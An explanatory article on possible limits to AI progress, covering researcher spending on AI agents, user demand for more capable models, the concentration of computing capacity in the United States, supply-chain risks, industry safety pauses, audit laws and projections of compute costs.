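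Total spending can rise even when each task gets cheaper. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. OpenAI's researchers evidently value their AI agents. In a survey, their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. But the survey is a poor measure of how much research the agents produce, so nobody can say whether the benefit is growing as fast as the spending.

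### Do users still want more capable models?

Airlines stopped buying faster aircraft when passengers wouldn't pay for the extra speed. Something similar may be happening in parts of the AI market. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Its benchmark therefore leaves out fields such as government and real estate and concentrates on those where top models should matter most, including chip design and biology. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but it would not show whether users in other fields had stopped benefiting.

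Some users want a different kind of improvement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi reports mostly negative reactions to the new Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. He thinks people mostly have enough artificial intelligence and would like some "artificial wisdom".

Other evidence suggests plenty of room for better models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer would gain a lot if a model that nearly met this standard improved enough to meet it, whereas an airliner passenger gains little from arriving an hour earlier. Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

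### How much depends on the United States?

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The American share is higher than China's 57% share of solar installations in 2025. Several competing companies own the American capacity, which makes it less vulnerable to one firm's mistakes, but a single national policy could affect all of them.

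Supply also depends on a few manufacturers. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped for Google in one quarter of 2026. That increase was large enough to raise global growth in computing power, so a disruption at Broadcom could slow it. Stewart cites Epoch research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

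Local opposition is another possible constraint. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, from the newsletter that published Linford (2026), reported that companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost about $1.8 trillion in value after votes on data centres in November. The timing alone doesn't show that the votes caused the fall. This warning sign is present in AI, but it doesn't indicate when growth might slow, since solar power depended on China for years before that dependence mattered.

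### Could safety concerns stop progress?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 over safety concerns, and OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Like the rules on sonic booms, these restrictions protect people other than the customers, but the companies adopted them voluntarily, while the US ban on overland booms has been law since 1973. Releases were interrupted only briefly, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

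The pauses may have longer-lasting effects on how companies use their staff. OpenAI says that documented work on safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, rose 77% from January to September. Growth picked up after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Some of that work came from new employees, but some from researchers who would otherwise have worked on other things.

Governments could impose stricter limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower progress and recently published a second essay on what AI legislation should include. According to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits are emerging in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. An audit requirement can delay a model without limiting how capable it may become. A law that capped training from a set date, like the deadline in China's solar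 reform, would be a much better warning sign.

### Does any limit give a date?

METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back AI progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during its work at Anthropic.

If the amount of computing capacity added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, it will be about 39 times as large in 2030 as in 2026. The cost of adding that much will depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper.

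| Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Spending in 2030, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times |
| 30% | 9 times |
| 40% | 5 times |

Even the lowest figure would require a very large increase in revenue or borrowing. As with Borkar's calculation of processor power, something has to change, but the figures don't show what or when. Companies could spend less by finding better algorithms, or investors could accept losses for longer than expected.

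A financial limit might also take effect gradually. If the computing capacity added each year stayed at its 2026 level and nobody retired any chips, total capacity in 2030 would still be 3.4 times its 2026 level, compared with 39 times if total capacity kept growing at its 2026 rate.
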